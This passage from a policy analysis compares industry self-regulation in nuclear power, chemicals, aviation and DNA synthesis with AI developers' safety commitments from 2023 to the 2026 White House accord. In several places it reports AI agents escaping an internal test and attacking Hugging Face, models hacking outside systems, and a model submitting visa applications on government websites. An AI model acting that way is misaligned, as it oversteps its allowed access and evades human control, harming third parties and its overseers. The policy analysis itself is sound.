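Plants face pressure from insurers and also from the NRC, which can close them. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much effect. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

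The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years of operation before Three Mile Island, and American reactors have run for more than 4,000 since. If the risk had stayed constant, the chance of a single accident falling in the first 400 reactor-years would have been slightly under one in ten. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a possible one. If safety did improve, the NRC deserves some of the credit because it tightened its own rules after the accident.

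INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found corrosion that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

There is better evidence that INPO made plants more reliable. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place, so a utility that follows INPO's advice may save money. AI developers might likewise profit from rules that make their agents more reliable, but they would not get this benefit from a rule that slows their work.

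Utilities could also easily help one another. Rees notes that there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them. Many sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by sharing solutions with one another. An AI company that shared its solutions might help a rival overtake it.

INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo, a start-up backed by Altman, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another start-up, said it was too early to commit fully. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen how INPO improves efficiency and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

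Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the threat of NRC action helps keep that culture strong, fewer inspections could weaken it. A government could make the same mistake with AI by relaxing its own supervision because a shared protocol seemed to be working. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

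### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

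Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't set results for companies to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of their study the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

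The association had limited power to be stricter, partly because competition law often restricts how rivals can penalize one another. INPO can leave the toughest penalties to insurers and the NRC.

King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

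Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. From 1990, the rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection, because membership made careless companies look much like careful ones.

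When each company is compared only with itself before and after it joined or left, companies still did worse as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies changed their membership during the study, so this comparison had little data. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined.

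Companies with the hardest pollution problems may have been the most likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by relying on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants join. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then comes under the programme too, although nothing in Louisiana prompted the decision. Researchers can compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants owned by non-members to get a fairer measure of the effect of membership.

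Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found that membership raised air pollution by 7–9% for a given plant size, but only under some of its assumptions. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

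The same researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save about $180 million a year.

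A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice on good practice is most useful to a company that already wants the result. AI developers have a strong commercial reason to stop their agents from deleting customers' files, but less reason to spend money reducing a risk that would fall on everyone. Progress on everyday failures may therefore be weak evidence of whether a protocol is reducing the risk of catastrophe.

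### What outside certification changed

Many critics thought Responsible Care's weakness was that nobody outside the companies checked them. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported on Lenox's research and included an industry spokesman's reply that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced outside verification for security. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor.

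Adding third-party certification made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

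One likely explanation is that the auditors were certifying management systems. A company can have a complete set of procedures, pass its audit and go on polluting as before. An embedded evaluator would have the same problem if they confirmed that an AI developer has a testing procedure but didn't ask what happens after a failed test.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says that effective programmes both face pressure from government or campaigners and have impartial checks on compliance. The certification studies suggest that these checks achieve little if the rules are vague and nobody punishes poor results.

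### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to find hazards before they caused accidents. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains how the system works:

1. Airlines pool flight data and confidential reports from their staff.
2. Analysts search the data for signs of danger.
3. CAST develops a remedy, which airlines adopt voluntarily.
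4. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the danger, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

By 2018 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had adopted more than 100 remedies, and the companies sharing data operated 99% of American commercial flights. The data showed, for example, that a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground was giving so many false alarms that pilots had begun to take it less seriously. Analysts worked out what was causing the false alarms, and fewer were reported.

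The system depends on people admitting their mistakes. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported it themselves. They told investigators they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. The FAA doesn't punish such honest mistakes, but it acts against recklessness and can stop an airline from flying. A shared AI protocol could similarly protect staff who report that an agent has escaped or that they have set up a test wrongly.

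The FAA reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It gives the credit to CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and nobody has separated their effects. Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk per passenger has halved roughly every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024):

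| Period | Passengers boarding for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

If American flying had only followed this trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50% in CAST's first decade instead of 83%. CAST may account for some of the difference, but fatal crashes are so rare that one or two large ones can change the figure for a whole decade. Safe flying also depends on more than better aircraft. Airlines all over the world buy similar aircraft, yet the risk in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group. Training, infrastructure and supervision probably account for much of that gap.

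Safety data is of little use if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the earlier warnings. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Tracking data show that helicopters and aeroplanes came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. An FAA system for detecting risky encounters produced 874 reports on the area in three years, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near collision.

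Air traffic controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near collision in the same area in 2013, and they repeated the suggestion in later years. Their superiors at the FAA did not adopt it or tell them why. The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so it was responsible for correcting itself.

The army did not take part in the industry's data sharing, and helicopter operators often did not know they had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. Controllers had also become used to false alarms. According to research that Homendy cites, 81–87% of the alerts that warn controllers of a possible collision are a nuisance. In the half-hour before the crash, an alert was sounding during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions.

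An AI protocol would therefore have to specify who must respond to an incident report and how soon, and require someone outside the company to check that they did.

### DNA synthesis

Biologists can order DNA online and receive it by post. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The piece was harmless by itself, but the order showed that suppliers might unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus.

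In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members compare the full sequence of every gene order with databases of dangerous organisms. They also check who the customer is, keep records, refuse suspicious orders and report them to the authorities. IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the founders' share of the world's capacity at about 80%.

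If DNA suppliers with 80% of the market refuse an attacker's order, the attacker can try one of the others. The protocol for DNA therefore needs to cover nearly everyone, as does a shared AI protocol if one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe. In aviation, by contrast, most passengers benefit if airlines with 80% of flights adopt a remedy for an ordinary accident. The 80% figure for DNA is also from 2009, and it does not cover laboratories that make their own DNA on benchtop machines.

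Screening DNA orders costs suppliers money, and most of the benefit goes to people who aren't their customers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of developing screening tools among the main obstacles, along with the difficulty of extending screening to more countries and to benchtop machines. It presents a shared screening tool as a way to reduce these obstacles. AI developers could similarly share the software they use to monitor agents, so that smaller companies don't have to build their own.

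It is also hard to know whether screening works. Researchers don't fully agree on which sequences are dangerous. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group began building a standard set of test sequences, partly because definitions of the risk are ambiguous. Treangen, Godbold and colleagues compared screening tools to see whether they flag the same sequences.

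In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. Two years later, a team led by Microsoft reported that the software used to screen DNA orders missed many versions of harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After the software makers issued corrections, their programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The Microsoft team gave them time to do this before publishing, which is a good model for how AI developers might handle a flaw that affects them all.

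Governments at first offered only advice, starting with American guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. This put pressure on suppliers through their customers, as the National Institutes of Health had once done to laboratories through its grants. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy in May 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty in the European Union. Such a law would apply to suppliers that never joined the IGSC, but only if they sell in the territory it covers.

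### How the four compare

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | INPO staff and other utilities' experts | Self-assessment, then outside certification from 2005 | FAA inspectors and shared flight data | Companies screen their own orders |
| Penalty | Bad grades, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | FAA enforcement, but not for honest mistakes | Little beyond exclusion from the consortium |
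| Government backing | Strong | Little for the codes themselves | Strong | Advice at first, then conditions on research funding |
| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Very high | High, mainly through reputation | High, through passengers' confidence | Moderate, mainly through the threat of stricter rules |
| Result | More reliable plants and no comparable accident since 1979 | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents, no clear effect from certification | Large fall in deaths, with several causes | Most suppliers failed the 2023 test |

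Nuclear power and aviation have the best records, and in both industries a regulator can shut a company down. Four cases are too few to prove that this power is the reason, especially since nuclear utilities and airlines also lose a lot of money when they have an accident. But the chemical industry's strong shared interest in its reputation did not by itself make its members pollute less.

A legislature could copy the nuclear rule and make every frontier AI developer contribute to the damages when one of them causes a disaster. Each company would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. That incentive would not extend to catastrophes so large that nobody could collect the money.

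Three of the four industries learned from accidents that people could survive and study. Even after Bhopal, which killed thousands, the rest of the world could still change its rules. The aviation industry relied on past crashes for decades, and *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, found that the government's safety work still concentrated on the causes of earlier accidents. The DNA companies, by contrast, began screening together after a journalist's harmless order showed them what could go wrong. AI developers can learn from failures like the Hugging Face attack, but not from one that ends in human extinction.

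## What AI developers have promised and done since 2023

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, and their record of keeping them is the most direct evidence of how they would treat a shared protocol. They have been better at testing models and publishing policies than at taking steps that would let a rival get ahead.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing new models before release with some outside help, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models and publishing models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. None of the commitments specified when a company should slow down or stop development.

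In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Those figures measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about how, because details would help a thief. But a promise that only the company can check does little to reassure its rivals, so a low score for disclosure is still a bad sign for a shared protocol.

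A more specific promise, also made in July 2023, was kept less well. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then. Unlike most of the White House commitments, the promise included a number, but nobody outside the company could see how much computing power the team received.

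Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Rival developers can compare safety methods through the Forum, but it has no power over what its members train or release.

### The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks

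At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Four more companies joined later.

In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks, out of 20 that had promised to. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it about six months late.

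Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies had published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, but almost none had put a figure on the risk they would tolerate or specified a capability at which they would pause development.

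The same researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12. This is a good argument for a shared protocol, because developers could improve a lot by copying one another. But the researchers scored what each framework contains, and a company with a thin framework may be more careful in practice than one that ignores a thorough framework.

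Vague promises also make breaches hard to prove. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while the company said it had tested the model properly. The commitments call for transparency but set no date for publishing test results, so nobody could settle the argument from the text.

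The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show compliance with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Week in AI Governance* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that committed to signing. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it had accepted the unenforceable White House and Seoul commitments. Meta may have had other objections to the code, which also covers copyright, but its refusal suggests that companies that sign an unenforceable pledge won't necessarily sign a binding one.

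### Clauses that apply when a rival is careless

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. Under the version of its Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, it may lower its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm that the risk had really changed
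- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made a similar point more loosely, saying that the value of its precautions to society depended on whether other developers took them too. Meta's framework that month reserved its strictest treatment for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model would not qualify if a rival's model already gave an attacker the same help.

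These clauses make most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from company C, company B adds little danger by failing to block the same instructions, and customers lose something if B blocks too much. This reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because an unsafe system at B could cause a catastrophe by itself, even if C already has one. As in the earlier example of five developers, the careful ones add to the total risk if they respond by relaxing their own precautions.

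A competitor clause can also let one company's lapse weaken safeguards at others. Suppose C releases a model without a safeguard, and B, which has promised only to stay stricter than C, cuts its own safeguard to a light filter. A can now point to two rivals with weaker protection than its own. All three may have followed their frameworks, yet the least careful company has roughly set the level of care at the other two.

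A protocol would still probably need a clause of this kind. In the assurance game, holding back is a developer's best choice only while its rival does the same, so a promise to hold back whatever happens may not be believable. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment would at least warn the public and the other developers. A protocol could also have an outside body, rather than the company that wants to relax its rules, decide whether the rival has really broken the rules.

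### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise by a developer to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. A footnote added in a later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

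The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. But Anthropic could comply partly because it could also change what the threshold required. Days before the release, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the weights.

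In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to stop from the third version of its policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Time reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

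The revision is strong evidence for the claim from the theory of races that a company will not bind itself to stop while its rivals can continue. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would break an agreement that also bound its rivals. The new policy is arguably more honest than the old one, since Anthropic might well have abandoned the original promise as soon as it became hard to keep. It also leaves the decision whether to stop with the company's leaders, who have to judge whether they are winning.

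### The six companies that signed the White House accord

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies had publicly agreed that development should slow down, most of them by endorsing Amodei's essay of 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identified the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. It also pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow development of their own models at any time.

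The companies signed something more modest than the industry-wide standards body that Hassabis had proposed. On 29 September Trump hosted their leaders at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord covers existing models as well as future systems smarter than people.

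OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
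2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The first layer covers training as well as release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. The third is a check on whether the controls work, which is better than checking whether the company has the right procedures on paper. Certification under Responsible Care was probably weak because it checked procedures instead.

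The accord does not say what happens if the answer is no. None of its four layers specifies a test result that would require a company to stop training, or limits how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories don't have to inspect one another or pause when one of them finds a danger. Each company's promise covers its own work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a sentence that makes this clear: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

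Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. This is closer to self-policing, as Trump described it on other occasions, than to what he told reporters in a remark quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, "They're going to be policing each other". An auditor hired this way could have the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

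Compared with the earlier agreements, the accord has a clearer structure for checking but fewer signatories:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at signing | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Any Chinese developer | No | Yes | No |
| When to stop | Not stated | At thresholds each company sets | Not stated |
| Outside checks | Some outside testing | At each company's discretion | An auditor for each company |
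| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier agreements but not the accord. Nvidia's signature could have mattered more than most, because Nvidia supplies the chips other developers need. But the four layers concern how companies manage their own models, and don't call for Nvidia to refuse chips to a developer that breaks the rules.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Ordinary consumer law might already make a company liable for falsely telling its customers it had an independent auditor, but it would not require the company to have one.

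The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start and said it was an accord "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign the accord, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If six companies can agree only on what the least willing of them will accept, that would help explain why the accord does not address pace.

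Deutscher notes that several of the measures were already in place at the companies that signed. Such a pledge doesn't show that any of them would accept a new burden, but it may still be useful if it stops them from dropping the measures later or brings the least careful company up to the level of the others.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI held an event to present products that would make AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing part of the work described in the accord's second layer, and its management did not listen to them. An independent board committee might have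 helped if the warnings had reached it.

OpenAI had postponed its public share offering on safety grounds, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. By raising money privately, OpenAI avoids some of the pressure of the stock market, but people who invest that much will still expect it to grow.

### From principles to deadlines

The accord set no dates. The White House assigned the follow-up to a task force it calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An accident prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force had adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

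Anthropic had responded on its own before then. In a report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones, and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did this even though it makes the tests less realistic.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines they agreed:

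| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

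The accord's dates make it much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal will be informative. The White House published the commitments, so a company that misses one will embarrass the administration as well as itself.

The five deadlines still require the companies only to set up an arrangement, not to show that it works. A company could meet them all with a weak standard and an auditor who has barely begun. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards", so the six companies could each set a different minimum.

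The companies have also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that, according to Deutscher, the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several leading AI companies. If the signatories adopted one audit standard and published their results in the same format, the accord would be much closer to the shared protocol that Hassabis's standards body could have run.

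Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, who doubted the companies' sincerity when they sought an exemption from competition law, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. His presence may make companies feel safer discussing common standards, but it does not protect them from private lawsuits like the one their subscribers filed.

### Anthropic's waiting period and postponed training run

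In November, METR found that Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei admits there is a tension, because leading by example works better for a company at the front, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published the same month, described steps that Anthropic was taking alone and that he hopes to "formalize over time". Two directly affected the company's speed. Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, and would delay pretraining its next frontier model until January.

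Two weeks is a small part of a development cycle. If a company takes three months to build each model, a 14-day wait reduces its output from four generations a year to about 3.5. Even if the wait slowed all of Anthropic's progress in the same proportion, its pace would still be about 1.7 times the earlier rate, down from twice. Returning to the earlier rate would take a wait of about three months for each model.

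Like any short wait, this one is more useful for safety testing than for pacing development. It also gives Anthropic practice in withholding a valuable new tool from its researchers, which any longer wait would require.

Postponing a training run for at least six weeks is a larger sacrifice. At its recent speed, Anthropic could do in six weeks what used to take about twelve. The company was also going public, and investors might have preferred better news. The decision is therefore some evidence against Karpf's expectation that Anthropic will revise any commitment that gets in its way. But the delay applies to pretraining, and Anthropic can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. It also had an unreleased model well ahead of its best public one. The postponement probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, perhaps much less.

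Anthropic chose how long both measures last and can end them at any time. They are consistent with its revised scaling policy, under which the company may slow down when it believes it is ahead. If that is why Anthropic adopted them, it would have a reason to speed up again as soon as a rival catches up.

OpenAI replied by proposing common limits on capability or on pretraining loss. Either could restrain the industry more than a two-week wait at one company, but neither obliges OpenAI to do anything until others agree. OpenAI did accept one disadvantage immediately by publishing its own loss figures.

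There was less enthusiasm outside the industry's two leaders. Terry's report that the November proposals were received coolly is consistent with the accord, in which all six companies agreed on auditors but not on speed. Trust and innovation conflict, at least in the short run, whenever a developer has to leave a finished model unused while someone checks it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which earns more when developers buy more chips, had said the opposite at the signing: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict."

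### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

Anthropic and OpenAI have coordinated on what to keep secret. Their AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and the companies told the US government. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

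On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research. At the meeting two days earlier, the task force and the signatories of the accord had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

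This resembles the physicists' decision in 1940 to withhold the measurement of carbon. Several conditions made agreement easier. Only two companies had to agree, and each could name the findings it was withholding. Neither loses many customers by keeping an attack on encryption secret, and both would suffer if criminals used one. The government also wanted secrecy. An agreement to slow AI development has almost none of these advantages.

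Secrecy helps only if people repair the weak systems before someone else finds the same flaws, and repairs can take decades. In 2005, researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data has not changed. The US government does not plan to stop using it completely until the end of 2030. If outsiders are only about six months behind the leading companies, they may find the new weaknesses long before everyone has replaced the affected software.

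The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Researchers can't design a replacement for a flawed system if they don't know about the flaw. Before publishing a weakness, the companies could warn the people able to repair the software, as the Microsoft team did with DNA screening. Rivals would then need to agree on who receives the warning and when to publish, which are much easier to write down than a safe speed for building AGI.
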